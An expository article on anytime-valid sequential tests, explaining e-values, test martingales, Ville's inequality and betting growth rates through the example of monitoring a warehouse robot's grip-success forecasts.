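# Anytime-valid sequential tests of a deployed agent's predictive model

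## An agent's predictions and the problem of repeated checking

An anytime-valid sequential test lets its user check the result after every new observation, and stop at any time, without weakening the test's guarantee about false alarms. For a deployed agent, the test compares the forecasts of the agent's predictive model with what happens and raises an alarm when the mismatch grows too large for chance to explain. The agent can be a robot, an industrial controller or a language model that operates software, as long as it has a rule that assigns probabilities to its next observation. The mathematics comes from sequential analysis, the study of data that arrive one item at a time, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Most of the work that applies it to agents' models dates from 2025 and 2026.

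### The loop and the record it leaves

At each step the agent has a history of past actions and observations. It picks an action. Its predictive model, the rule that assigns probabilities to the next observation given the history and the action, produces a forecast. Then the observation arrives, joins the history, and the cycle starts over. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, write the loop as a product. With π for the agent's policy and ν for its model of the world, the probability of a whole history is the product, over all steps, of

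π(action | history) × ν(observation | history, action).

Their observations include a reward, which makes no difference here. The agent determines the first factor, and the monitor tests the second. The forecast may depend on the entire history, so the loop covers worlds in which no situation repeats exactly.

The action has to stay in that second factor. Bortolato (2026), in *Betting against the simulator*, tests the claim that the forecast distribution is the true one after every history, given the action taken. The test remains valid however the agent chooses its actions, even if it responds to the monitor's readings. A monitor that instead compares outcomes with a forecast averaged over possible actions can make a correct model look wrong. Bortolato proves that once an agent settles on one action, such a monitor's evidence against a correct model can grow exponentially. However, Bortolato's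 test has no outcomes for actions the agent never takes, so a robot that always uses the lift can keep a badly wrong model of the stairs undetected indefinitely.

Each pass through the loop adds a forecast and its outcome to the record. Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Monitoring*, contrast this observed record with a hidden one, which would pair each forecast with the true distribution behind the outcome. Each outcome is a single draw from that distribution, and the agent collects these draws in its normal operation. One draw shows very little, since even a perfect forecaster sometimes sees a one-in-a-hundred event, so the evidence has to accumulate over many draws. Without assumptions about the environment, that evidence covers only past forecasts and guarantees nothing about future ones.

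### What an alarm would be for

Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, describes a robot near a cliff. Its planner keeps a wider margin from the edge when the estimate of the robot's position is more uncertain. If the stated uncertainty is too small, the planner leaves too little margin and the robot goes over the edge, even though the planner is working correctly.

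More formal safety work has the same dependence. Engineers can sometimes prove that an agent will meet a specification, but *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proof is about the model. If the real system differs from the model, the guarantee may be void, and nothing in the proof will reveal this. The paper proposes using the alarm as a trigger for a supervisory control layer or a human overseer.

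An agent that keeps learning still needs a separate test of its predictions. Cohen and Hutter's agent is very cautious: it weighs many world-models by Bayes' rule, plans for the worst among the plausible ones, and sometimes lets a mentor choose the action. Yet their theorems assume that the true environment is among the models. Bayes' rule only compares the models with one another, so if all of them are wrong, the least bad one can end up with nearly all the weight and the agent will look confident. Cohen and Hutter can make the assumption harmless by including an enormous class of models, but nobody can carry out the resulting computation. An agent that can be built has a smaller class, and testing its forecasts against observed outcomes does not assume that the true environment is in that class.

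### A robot that fails three times too often

Suppose a warehouse robot's model gives each attempt to grip a parcel a 0.95 chance of success, but the true chance is 0.85. If the attempts are independent, the model predicts about 5 failures in 100 attempts, while the robot will actually fail about 15 times. Any single failure is compatible with either success rate.

The discrepancy can arise in two ways, which call for different tests. The model may have been wrong from the start, perhaps because the engineers measured the grip on dry boxes and the warehouse is damp. Statisticians call this misspecification. Valentin's simulated robot, for example, slides slightly to one side as it moves, but its motion model omits the slide, so the forecasts are off from the first step. Alternatively, the model may have been right until the environment changed, as when the gripper's rubber pads wore out in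 the fourth month. This is usually called drift, though Valentin uses that word for the sideways slide, which never changes.

A test built for one case can be useless in the other. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) presents PITMonitor, a method that tests only for changes in the statistical pattern of forecast errors. By design, it does not flag a model that is wrong in a stable way. For example, if a gripper has failed 15% of the time since its first day, there is no change for PITMonitor to detect.

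With simple counting, it is also easy to make the opposite mistake and miss a real change. Suppose the robot matches its model for 900 attempts and then fails at the higher rate for 100. Over all 1,000 attempts, the model predicts 50 failures and the robot has about 60. The standard deviation of the count is about 7, so 60 is unremarkable. Over the last 100 attempts, the robot has about 15 failures against a predicted 5, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. That difference is too large to put down to chance easily, but the 900 earlier attempts dilute it in the full count. Counting only from when the pads wore out would avoid this, but nobody knows when that was. CUSUM-type methods are designed to detect a change without knowing when it began.

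In both versions, the operator wants to know how often the monitor will raise an alarm when the model is fine, and how many parcels the robot will drop before the alarm when the model is wrong.

### One look at a fixed time

The null hypothesis is the claim under test, here that every attempt succeeds with probability 0.95. A false alarm occurs when the monitor raises an alarm while the null hypothesis is true. A missed detection occurs when the null hypothesis is false and the monitor raises no alarm.

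The standard tool for such a test is the p-value, which is the probability, computed under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Suppose the operator decides beforehand to look once, after 100 attempts. If the model is right, the probability of ten or more failures is 0.028 and the probability of nine or more is 0.063, so a test at the 5% level raises an alarm at ten or more failures. Its false-alarm rate is 2.8%, and if the true chance of success is 0.85 from the start, it misses the error 5.5% of the time.

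That test is reasonable, but the operator has to wait for its result. Suppose the robot drops 6 of its first 20 parcels. The p-value at that point is about 0.0003, and it would be foolish to let the robot continue to 100 attempts only because the protocol requires it. In *Always Valid Inference*, Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) make this argument for companies that compare two versions of a web page. These companies kept checking unfinished tests because checking was easy and an early answer was worth money. Johari and colleagues argue that the statistics should adapt to this habit. The argument is stronger for a deployed agent, because the whole purpose of the monitor is to stop early.

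But the guarantee behind the p-value covers one look, at a time fixed in advance. An operator who acts on the first p-value below 0.05 has replaced the fixed time with a stopping time, a rule under which the decision to stop at any step depends only on what has happened up to that step. (This excludes a rule such as "stop just before the robot drops its first parcel", which would require knowledge of the future.) Ramdas and Wang (2024) explain in *Hypothesis testing with e-values* that, under the null hypothesis, the p-value at any fixed step n falls below α with probability at most α, but the p-value at the stopping time is below α by construction whenever the rule stops. The false-alarm rate is therefore the probability that the rule ever stops, which no fixed-sample calculation limits.

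### How the false-alarm rate climbs

*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the numbers for a clinical trial of two equally good treatments. The organisers run a two-sided 5% test on all the data collected so far at equally spaced intervals, and stop at the first significant result.

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
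| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| no limit | 100% |

These values are for a normally distributed response with known variance, and Pocock reports broadly similar results for other kinds of data. Ten 5% tests on one accumulating dataset give at least one false alarm 19% of the time, compared with about 40% for ten independent tests, each on its own batch of data. The rate is lower because nine-tenths of the data in the tenth test was already in the ninth, so the two usually give the same result.

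The last row still needs explaining. Let Z be the number of failures minus the number expected under the model, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. If the model is right, Z at any fixed step behaves roughly like a standard normal variable, and the two-sided 5% test raises an alarm when Z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Consider only the checks at steps 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on. At each of these, nine-tenths of the data are new since the previous one, so Z is close to a fresh draw, with about a 5% chance of raising an alarm. If the stream never ends, there are infinitely many such checks, so the test will eventually raise a false alarm.

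By the law of the iterated logarithm, the peaks of Z keep returning to near √(2 ln ln n) with probability 1, where n is the number of observations. This value grows without limit, so Z eventually passes any fixed threshold. Statisticians call repeated checking until Z passes the threshold "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

Crossing a strict threshold through repeated checking can take a very long time. The envelope √(2 ln ln n) passes 1.96 at around 900 observations, but it reaches 3 only near 10³⁹. *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014) quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who considered the objection to repeated checking theoretical because anyone hoping to reach three standard deviations just by continuing to sample might need billions of years. His argument is reasonable for strict thresholds but not for the 5% level, where Pocock's table gives a false-alarm rate more than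 seven times the nominal value after 100 looks. An agent that acts once a second can be checked that many times in under two minutes.

The effect shows up in real tools. Johari and colleagues show a dashboard from a commercial testing service that crossed its 95% significance line during a test of two identical web pages. Farran ran seven standard drift detectors from the software library river on streams in which nothing changed for 2,500 steps. Four of them raised a false alarm in more than 90% of the runs. Tuning might well improve these figures, because Farran left every detector on its default settings, and two of the four needed a yes-or-no error signal, which Farran made by counting any error above the training median as a failure. The other three had rates of 9.2%, 6.0% and 0.9%. The lowest rate was for ADWIN, a detector that compares older and newer stretches of the stream. Farran's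 own monitor had a higher rate, 3.8%, but its false alarm probability is at most 5% for a stream of any length, provided the forecast errors are independent and keep the same distribution. ADWIN's guarantee covers each window of data separately, and the number of windows grows with the stream.

### Why a stricter threshold does not settle it

Pocock's remedy was to use a stricter significance level at each look. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%, each test must use a level of 2.94% for two looks, 1.58% for five, 1.06% for ten and 0.75% for twenty. In his example of a lymphoma trial with five planned analyses, the fifth gave a p-value below 0.05. This would have been significant had it been the only analysis, but it was above the required 0.0158, and Pocock calls the result interesting but inconclusive.

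This works when someone can state the maximum number of looks in advance, as in a trial with a planned number of patients. A warehouse robot, however, handles parcels with no agreed end point, and *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) observes that people may stop, audit or update a deployed system at any time. If the run never ends, every fixed significance level above zero fails, by the same law of the iterated logarithm. Either the threshold for the test statistic has to rise as the data accumulate, or the monitor has to track a different quantity, such as an e-value, that is unlikely ever to grow large while the model is right.

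Kurečka and colleagues state the requirement in terms of the time of the first alarm, which is infinite if no alarm ever comes. If the model is right, the probability that this time is finite must be at most α over an unbounded run. A monitor that never raises an alarm meets this requirement, so the requirement is useful only alongside a bound on how many parcels fall to the floor before the first alarm.

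## E-values, test martingales and the bound on false alarms

A monitor can meet this requirement by betting against the model. It starts with 1 unit of play money and, before each attempt, places a bet at odds that would be fair if the model were right. If the model is right, no bet has a positive expected profit, so a large profit is evidence that the model is wrong.

### A bet on one parcel

Suppose the engineers suspect that the warehouse robot's true success rate is 0.85 instead of the model's 0.95. The natural bet multiplies the monitor's money by 0.85/0.95, or about 0.895, after a success and by 0.15/0.05 = 3 after a failure. Each factor is the probability of the outcome at the suspected rate divided by its probability under the model. If the model is right, the expected factor is

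0.95 × (0.85/0.95) + 0.05 × 3 = 0.85 + 0.15 = 1,

so the monitor expects neither gain nor loss.

This factor is an e-value, which means a nonnegative statistic whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1. Markov's inequality turns that definition into a bound on false alarms. Take an e-value E and an error level α. When E is at least 1/α, the product αE is at least 1, and otherwise αE is at least 0. So αE is never smaller than a variable that equals 1 when E ≥ 1/α and 0 when it does not. The expected value of that variable is the probability that E ≥ 1/α, and therefore, under the null hypothesis,

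P(E ≥ 1/α) ≤ α × (expected value of E) ≤ α.

With α = 0.05, an e-value reaches 20 with probability at most 5% if the model is right.

An ordinary significance test is also a bet of this kind. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (Shafer, 2019) describes a 5% test as a ticket that costs 1 and pays 20 if the result falls in the rejection region and nothing otherwise. Shafer wants statisticians to report what their bets paid, partly because everyone knows that a gambler can win by luck, but readers tend to forget that luck can also produce a small p-value.

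### Wealth over many attempts

One parcel can multiply the monitor's stake by at most 3, so the monitor has to reinvest all its wealth at each attempt. Its wealth is the running product of these factors. Suppose the robot that dropped 6 of its first 20 parcels had four of those drops at attempts 3, 5, 9 and 11.

| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
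| Dropped? | no | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Wealth | 0.89 | 0.80 | 2.40 | 2.15 | 6.45 | 5.77 | 5.16 | 4.62 | 13.9 | 12.4 | 37.2 |

Wealth passes 20 at the eleventh parcel. If the operator lets the robot carry on regardless, it stands at 154 after all 20.

About ten successes cancel the wealth gained from one failure. If the model is correct, there are about nineteen successes per failure, so wealth usually shrinks. After 100 attempts with exactly the predicted 5 failures, it is 0.006. Its expected value is still 1 because a few rare runs, with far more failures than predicted, end with enormous wealth.

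A process like this is a test martingale. It is nonnegative, it starts at 1, and under the null hypothesis its expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. If M is the wealth, this follows in one line:

expected M at step t, given the past = (M at step t − 1) × (expected factor at step t, given the past) = M at step t − 1.

The operator needs a bound that covers every step together, but Markov's inequality applies only to wealth at one step chosen in advance. By Ville's inequality, the probability that a test martingale *ever* reaches 1/α under the null hypothesis is at most α.

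To prove the bound, suppose a gambler copies the monitor's bets but stops for good when wealth first reaches 1/α. Stopping multiplies wealth by 1 at every later step, which is also a fair bet, so the gambler's wealth is a test martingale too and has expected value 1 at any fixed step t. If the monitor's wealth reaches 1/α by step t, the gambler still has at least 1/α at step t. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the gambler has this much is at most α. This bound is the same for every t, so the probability that the monitor's wealth ever reaches 1/α is also at most α.

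An operator who wants a false-alarm rate of at most 5% can keep the alarm threshold at 20 for as long as the robot runs. The number of looks doesn't have to be planned in advance, as it does with Pocock's levels.

The actual false-alarm rate is usually somewhat below α because wealth overshoots the threshold. The robot's wealth triples at a failure, so it crosses 20 at a value between 20 and 60. In runs that never cross, wealth shrinks to nothing, so the runs that do cross must account for the entire expected value of 1. The probability of crossing is therefore 1 divided by the average wealth at the crossing, which puts the false-alarm rate between 1.7% and 5%. Working through the possible sequences gives a little over 3%. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, describe this overshoot as a second-order effect in practice, but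 it is larger here because the wealth grows in such large steps.

### Why the bet must come before the outcome

The proof assumes only that the expected factor at each step, given the past, is 1. The attempts can therefore depend on each other, and the policy and the model can change over time. Within each step, the agent must act, the model must issue its forecast, and the monitor must fix its bet, in that order, before the outcome arrives.

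As long as that order is kept, almost anything can adapt. As in Bortolato's test, the agent may choose its actions freely, because the odds come from the forecast for the action it took. The model may retrain every night, in which case the monitor bets at the new odds the next morning, and the null hypothesis is then that each forecast was correct when the model issued it. Shafer imagines a weather forecaster who decides each day, on a whim, whether to forecast rain or temperature. A sceptic can still start with a capital of 1 and bet against whatever forecast appears, and turning that capital into 1,000 within a year or two would be convincing evidence against the forecaster.

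If nobody has suggested 0.85, the monitor can estimate the failure rate from attempts 1 to t − 1 and use the estimate for its bet on attempt t. An engineer who reads the log after 400 attempts and begins to suspect one brand of tape can redirect the bets starting with attempt 401. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* proves that any number of such switches, made for any reason, preserve the guarantee as long as the accumulated wealth carries over.

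The guarantee fails if the monitor chooses its bet after seeing the outcome. Suppose it has a second bet, which backs a success rate of 0.98 and pays 0.98/0.95 = 1.032 after a success and 0.4 after a failure. Each bet is fair, but a monitor that always credits itself with whichever bet paid more collects 1.032 after every success and 3 after every failure. Its wealth can only rise, and it passes 20 by the 97th attempt even if the robot drops nothing. A programmer can make a milder version of this mistake by including the current outcome in the estimate that sets the current bet.

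The null hypothesis has to hold given all the information used to choose the bets, which may include information the model lacks. Suppose one box in ten is wet, wet boxes slip 32% of the time and dry ones 2%, and the model cannot tell them apart. Its forecast of 5% failures is correct given its inputs. A monitor with a moisture sensor could bet only on wet boxes, where the expected factor is 0.68 × 0.895 + 0.32 × 3 = 1.57, and would soon raise an alarm. That alarm may be useful, but it rejects a stronger claim than the model's forecast, namely that the failure rate is 5% even for boxes known to be wet.

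The log must also be complete. If the software crashes on some successful grips and never records them, or if someone reports only the most dramatic of several logs, the bound no longer applies. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* notes that no method based on the reported data alone can correct for this.

Optional stopping needs no separate precaution, because the optional stopping theorem guarantees that the expected value of a test martingale at any stopping time is at most 1. A gambler who doubles the stake after each loss until a win is certain to finish 1 ahead, but only with unlimited credit. The monitor cannot use this scheme because its wealth can never go below zero. Its wealth can reach zero if a bet returns nothing on some outcome, and no later evidence can then raise it. Ramdas and colleagues therefore advise against ever making such a bet. For example, a monitor that estimates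 the failure rate at zero after three good grips, and bets on that estimate, will lose all its wealth at the first drop.

### When the null hypothesis contains several models

So far the null hypothesis has been one exact forecast. If the operator wants an alarm only when the success rate is below 0.95, the null hypothesis becomes "at least 0.95", which includes rates such as 0.97. At 0.97, the expected factor is 0.97 × 0.895 + 0.03 × 3, or about 0.96, so wealth falls on average. The process is now a test supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value is at most its present value under every model in the null hypothesis. The same proof of Ville's inequality applies.

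The definition of an e-process is weaker still. It requires a nonnegative process whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 at every stopping time, but sets no separate condition on how the process moves from one step to the next. Suppose the warehouse is either dry throughout, with 5% failures, or damp throughout, with 25%, and the null hypothesis allows either. The monitor plays two games, one against each rate, and backs a failure rate of 15% in both. It reports the smaller of the two wealths. Whichever rate is true, the reported wealth never exceeds the wealth in the fair game against that rate, so its expected value at any stopping time is at most 1.

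Yet the report can rise on average under a true null hypothesis. After a failure at the first attempt, the two wealths are 3 and 0.6, and the monitor reports 0.6. If the warehouse is dry, the next report will be 0.68 with probability 0.95 and 0.36 with probability 0.05. The average is 0.664, which is more than 0.6, so the report is not a supermartingale. The guarantee still holds because the report was further below its limit than it had to be.

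Every test martingale is a test supermartingale, and every test supermartingale is an e-process, but the converses are false. (Polson and colleagues use "e-process" only for supermartingales.) When the null hypothesis is a single exact model, the broader classes offer no advantage, because for any e-process there is a test martingale that is always at least as large. They are useful when bets have to be valid for many models at once.

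### Likelihood ratios, Bayes factors and p-values

The robot's wealth after any number of attempts is a likelihood ratio: the probability of the whole record at a success rate of 0.85, divided by its probability at 0.95. Shafer shows that the payoff of any bet with expected value 1 under the model is also a likelihood ratio. Let P be the distribution that the model assigns to the next outcome y, and let S(y) be the payoff of such a bet. The products S(y)P(y) are nonnegative and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution Q, and S(y) = Q(y)/P(y). Every such bet therefore implies an alternative distribution to the model's, even if the bettor chose the bet arbitrarily.

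The tester can choose from endless rivals to the model. Greenland (2021), in *There are natural scores*, objects that a betting score is of little help to researchers until the aims of the study give a reason to choose it over other scores, and until examples deal with uncertainty about the sampling assumptions. The robot's bet is justified because the engineers had a damp warehouse in mind. The choice is harder when no one has a particular fault in mind, but a poor choice slows detection without affecting the false-alarm bound. Sampling assumptions are less of a concern here than in most research, because the model forecasts each outcome given the full history and the test adds no assumption of its own. However, a broken grip sensor can set off the alarm just as a wrong model can.

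A Bayes factor is a ratio of two likelihoods, each averaged over a prior distribution. It is an e-value if the null hypothesis is a single exact model, even when the rival side is averaged. If the null contains several models, it generally is not, because its expected value can exceed 1 under some of them. For example, if the null gives equal prior weight to a dry warehouse with 5% failures and a damp one with 25%, it predicts 15% failures on average. Against a rival rate of 30%, one attempt gives a Bayes factor of 0.30/0.15 = 2 after a failure and 0.70/0.85 = 0.82 after a success. Its expected value is 0.88 in the dry warehouse and 1.12 in the damp one. These average to 1 over the prior, but the bound on false alarms is not guaranteed for an operator whose warehouse is damp.

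The reciprocal of an e-value is always a valid p-value, by Markov's inequality. For a running test, 1 divided by the highest wealth so far is a p-value that stays valid at every stopping time. The reciprocal of a p-value is not generally an e-value, because if the null hypothesis is true and the p-value is uniform between 0 and 1, its reciprocal has an infinite expected value. For 6 drops in 20, the fixed-sample p-value was about 0.0003, and its reciprocal is about 3,000, compared with a wealth of 154. Shafer explains the gap by noting that the best all-or-nothing bet would have paid 3,000 if the gambler had known the result when choosing it.

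Formulas for turning a p-value into a legitimate e-value give widely different results. Shafer suggests 1/√p − 1, which gives 54 for the robot. Greenland finds that formula unnatural and prefers the negative logarithm of p, which gives 8. A monitor that bets from the start does not need to convert a p-value.

An auditor also needs to know the experimenter's stopping rule to compute a p-value, but not to compute an e-value. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* gives the example of eight coin tosses that come up heads, heads, tails and then heads five times. If the experimenter planned eight tosses, the p-value for a fair coin is 0.035. If the plan was to stop after five heads in a row, it is 0.078. An auditor who receives only the data cannot tell which is right. A bet on a 75% chance of heads gives an e-value of 8.5 under both plans. This is a practical advantage because logs from deployed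 agents tend to end for reasons nobody wrote down.

### Averaging bets, and a running interval for the success rate

An average of e-values is also an e-value, even if they come from the same data, because if each has an expected value of at most 1, so does their average. The monitor can therefore split its starting money, say half on a success rate of 0.85 and half on 0.70, and run the two bets separately. Its total wealth is always at least half of what it would have had by putting everything on the better bet. Ramdas and colleagues stress that the monitor must choose the weights before seeing the data.

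Multiplying e-values is valid in fewer cases than averaging them. It works along the sequence because each new factor has an expected value of at most 1 under the model, given the earlier ones. The product of two e-values from the same outcome can have an expected value above 1. For example, the square of the robot's single-attempt factor has an expected value of 1.21 under the model. An operator who runs one monitor on grip failures and another on grip force over the same attempts should therefore average their wealths.

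The monitor can also estimate the success rate by averaging over a continuous range of rivals. It plays a separate game against each candidate rate, with its starting money spread evenly over all rival rates from 0 to 1. At each step it keeps the candidates against which its wealth has never reached 20. These sets form a 95% confidence sequence, meaning that the true rate stays in all of them with probability at least 95%. The true rate drops out only if the monitor's wealth reaches 20 in the game against it. That is the only fair game, so by Ville's inequality this happens with probability at most 5%.

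After 6 failures in 20 attempts, the candidate success rates with wealth below 20 at that point run from 0.37 to 0.92. This range is wider than the exact fixed-sample interval for the same data, 0.46 to 0.88, because it has to allow for looking at any time. After 15 failures in 100 attempts, the range is 0.71 to 0.94, which excludes the model's 0.95 and gives the operator a rough estimate of how bad the grip is. All of these ranges assume a constant success rate, so if the pads are wearing out, there is no single true rate for them to contain.

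### From Ville's thesis to the e-value

Jean Ville proved the inequality in his 1939 thesis, which criticized Richard von Mises's attempt to define probability through random sequences. He also showed that an event has probability zero exactly when some betting strategy that never puts the bettor in debt makes the bettor infinitely rich if the event happens.

Wald's 1945 paper on sequential analysis used the likelihood ratio in a test with a stopping rule fixed in advance and two thresholds, one for rejecting the null hypothesis and one for accepting it. Herbert Robbins's work is closer to what an agent's monitor does. With Donald Darling in 1967, and in a 1970 paper, he developed confidence sequences and tests "of power one". These tests have no rule for accepting the null hypothesis. They continue until they reject it, which eventually happens with probability one if it is false.

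Few statisticians worked on these ideas until about 2017. Shafer's *Testing by betting* circulated in 2019 and was published in 2021. Several groups had different names for the same objects, and in 2020 Vovk, Shafer, Grünwald, Ramdas and Wang agreed on the term "e-value". Ramdas and Wang's 2025 book, *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, collects the theory.

### The cost in power

Power is the probability that a test detects a model that really is wrong. For a single look at a fixed time, e-values have less power than p-values, as people who try them often complain. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* gives the example of a two-sided test of a normal mean, where the p-value reaches 0.01 at 2.58 standard deviations but the e-value reaches 100 only at 3.27. Similarly, after the robot's 100 attempts, the one-look test needed 10 failures for an alarm, but wealth is above 20 only with 12 or more.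 An operator who looked at wealth only then would miss the faulty grip 16% of the time, compared with 5.5% with the one-look test.

Unlike the one-look test, the wealth monitor can be checked after every parcel. With a true success rate of 0.85, it raises its alarm within 38 attempts in about 55% of runs, and within 100 attempts in about 90%. At attempt 100, about 10% of faults are still undetected, compared with 5.5% for the one-look test. But the monitor has usually stopped the robot long before then, and it goes on to catch the remaining faults later.

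Wald's two-threshold test does even better in the setting it was designed for. To distinguish a fair coin from one with a 60% chance of heads, with both error rates at 5%, the best fixed-sample test needs 280 tosses. In simulations reported in *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, Wald's test needed an average of about 138 tosses when the coin was fair and 139 when it was biased. The fixed-sample test rejects fairness at 154 heads, even though the likelihood ratio of biased to fair is then 0.96 and a gambler betting on the biased coin would have lost money.

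In their book, Ramdas and Wang reply more generally that using e-values does not in itself reduce power. Any 5% test can be written as an e-value that equals 20 when the test rejects and 0 when it does not. They avoid such e-values because a single zero keeps the wealth at zero whatever the later evidence. Instead, they choose bets that maximise the growth rate of wealth, which suits a test that may continue indefinitely. An operator who will look only once, after a number of attempts fixed in advance, should use the fixed-sample test.

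## How fast evidence builds against a wrong model

The faster wealth grows from betting against a wrong model, the sooner the test detects the error. That growth depends as much on the choice of bet as on the size of the error.

### The growth rate of a bet

Wealth is a product of factors, so its logarithm is a sum, which is easier to average. With the bet on a success rate of 0.85, the natural logarithm of the warehouse monitor's wealth falls by 0.111 after each success and rises by 1.099 after each failure. If the robot really does succeed 85% of the time, the average change per attempt is

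0.85 × (−0.111) + 0.15 × 1.099 = 0.070.

This is the bet's growth rate, the expected increase in log-wealth per step under the true environment. By the law of large numbers, log-wealth after many attempts is close to 0.070 times the number of attempts, so wealth doubles about every ten attempts.

The same number measures how far the model's forecast is from the truth. For a true distribution Q and a model P, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is

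KL(Q‖P) = sum over outcomes y of Q(y) × log(Q(y)/P(y)).

The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric. If Q has a success rate of 0.85 and P has a success rate of 0.95, KL(Q‖P) is 0.070 but KL(P‖Q) is 0.051. KL(P‖Q) is the rate at which log-wealth falls per attempt if the model is right, which is why 100 attempts with the predicted 5 failures left the monitor with 0.006 of its starting wealth.

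No other bet grows faster than the likelihood ratio of Q to P. Every bet with expected value 1 under the model pays R(y)/P(y) for some distribution R, as Shafer showed, so its growth rate is the average of log(R/P) under Q. Splitting the logarithm gives

growth rate = KL(Q‖P) − KL(Q‖R).

The last term is never negative, by Gibbs' inequality (which follows from log x ≤ x − 1), and it is zero only if R = Q. The monitor should therefore bet according to its best estimate of the true probabilities, and it loses growth to the extent that this estimate is wrong.

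### From growth rate to waiting time

For an alarm at level α, log-wealth has to reach log(1/α). At a growth rate of KL(Q‖P) per step this takes about

log(1/α) / KL(Q‖P)

steps. For the robot at α = 0.05, that is 3.00/0.070, or about 43 attempts.

The true average is a little higher because wealth overshoots the threshold. By Wald's identity, the average number of attempts times the growth rate equals the average log-wealth at the alarm. The robot's wealth is between 20 and 60 at the alarm, so the average wait is between 43 and 58 attempts. Working through the possible sequences gives about 49. Polson and colleagues prove, under conditions on the tails of the log-likelihood ratio, that the correction to the simple formula is at most of order √log(1/α), so the formula's relative error shrinks as α shrinks.

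The delay varies a lot between runs. Orabona (2026), in *Optimal Priors for Betting Tests with Bounded Payoffs*, cites a limit theorem by Deep and Agrawal for a closely related test. For small α, the delay is approximately normal with variance V × log(1/α)/KL³, where V is the variance of a single change in log-wealth. If the same formula applies to the robot, where V is 0.187, the standard deviation is about 40 attempts at α = 0.05. That is nearly as large as the mean delay, which suggests the normal approximation is crude at this α, since a delay cannot be negative. At α = one in a million, the standard deviation is 86 and the mean is roughly 200.

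Stricter error levels lengthen the wait fairly little. Each tenfold reduction in α adds 2.30/0.070, or about 33 attempts, so the wait is 98 attempts at α = 0.001 and 197 at one in a million. The size of the model's error affects the wait far more. The table assumes that the model's predicted success rate is 0.95 throughout and that the monitor bets on the true rate.

| True success rate | Growth rate | Attempts at α = 0.05 | Attempts at α = 0.001 |
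|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.00099 | 3,020 | 6,960 |
| 0.90 | 0.021 | 145 | 334 |
| 0.85 | 0.070 | 43 | 98 |
| 0.70 | 0.32 | 9 | 21 |
| 0.50 | 0.83 | 4 | 8 |

For small errors, the KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the error, so halving the error quadruples the wait. (In the last two rows the overshoot is a large part of the total, and the formula is only a rough guide.)

An error of a given size is much easier to detect when it concerns an event to which the model gives a low probability. If the model predicts 0.999 and the true probability is 0.989, the error is one percentage point, as in the first row, but the wait at α = 0.05 is about 180 attempts instead of 3,020. If the model gives an event probability zero and the event occurs, that one observation refutes the model.

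An agent's forecasts usually vary from step to step, and only the wrong ones contribute to the growth of evidence against its model. If the robot's model is wrong only about parcels from one supplier, who sends one parcel in a hundred, the wait goes from 43 attempts to about 4,300. A monitor that doesn't bet on the other parcels loses nothing on them, but it still has to wait for that supplier's parcels to arrive.

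### Bets that lose against a wrong model

Suppose an engineer suspects that the gripper is badly broken and has the monitor bet on a success rate of 0.5. The factors are 0.50/0.95 = 0.526 after a success and 0.50/0.05 = 10 after a failure. If the true rate is 0.85, the growth rate is

0.85 × (−0.642) + 0.15 × 2.303 = −0.200.

The model is wrong and the engineer is right that the robot drops too many parcels, but the monitor's wealth still shrinks by about 18% per attempt. After 100 attempts with 15 drops, it is about two billionths. A few unlucky drops at the start can trigger an alarm, but most runs never produce one.

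The growth rate formula explains the loss. A bet on R gains only if R is closer to the truth than the model is, that is, if KL(Q‖R) is smaller than KL(Q‖P). Here KL(Q‖R) is 0.270 and KL(Q‖P) is 0.070, so the engineer's suspicion describes the robot less accurately than the model does. With a true success rate of 0.85, wealth grows for bets on any rate between about 0.69 and 0.95 and shrinks for bets outside that range. Low wealth therefore does not confirm a model, since the monitor may have bet on an even worse one.

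Yet the losing bet has a high expected payoff. Under the true probabilities, each attempt multiplies wealth by an average of 0.85 × 0.526 + 0.15 × 10 = 1.95, so *expected* wealth nearly doubles at every attempt and reaches about 10²⁹ after 100 attempts. Almost all of that comes from extremely rare runs with far more than 15 drops. An operator who watches one robot will see a typical run, in which wealth falls to nearly zero.

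The bet with the highest expected payoff stakes all the monitor's wealth on a failure. It multiplies that wealth by 20 if the robot drops the parcel and by 0 otherwise, which is fair under the model. Under the truth, the expected factor is 0.15 × 20 = 3. In 15% of runs, the robot drops the first parcel and the alarm sounds at once. In the other 85%, the wealth is zero after one parcel, so the monitor can never raise an alarm.

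Ramdas and colleagues call risking all of one's wealth on a single round "betting the farm", and note that maximising expected wealth, or a power of it, can lead to such bets. Maximising expected log-wealth cannot, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. John Kelly proposed this logarithmic criterion for repeated gambling in 1956. In 1961 Leo Breiman showed that, for independent rounds, it also asymptotically minimises the expected time to reach a distant wealth target. For a monitor, that target is 1/α.

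### Betting without knowing the error

The best bet depends on the true success rate, which the operator does not know. The operator can instead bet on the mildest fault worth detecting. For simple families such as success rates, Ramdas and colleagues note that this choice maximises the worst-case growth rate over all faults at least that severe. If the operator cares about success rates of 0.85 or lower, a bet on 0.85 grows at a rate of at least 0.070 against all of them. Against a true rate of 0.70, it grows at 0.25 instead of the best possible 0.32, so the wait is 12 attempts instead of 9.

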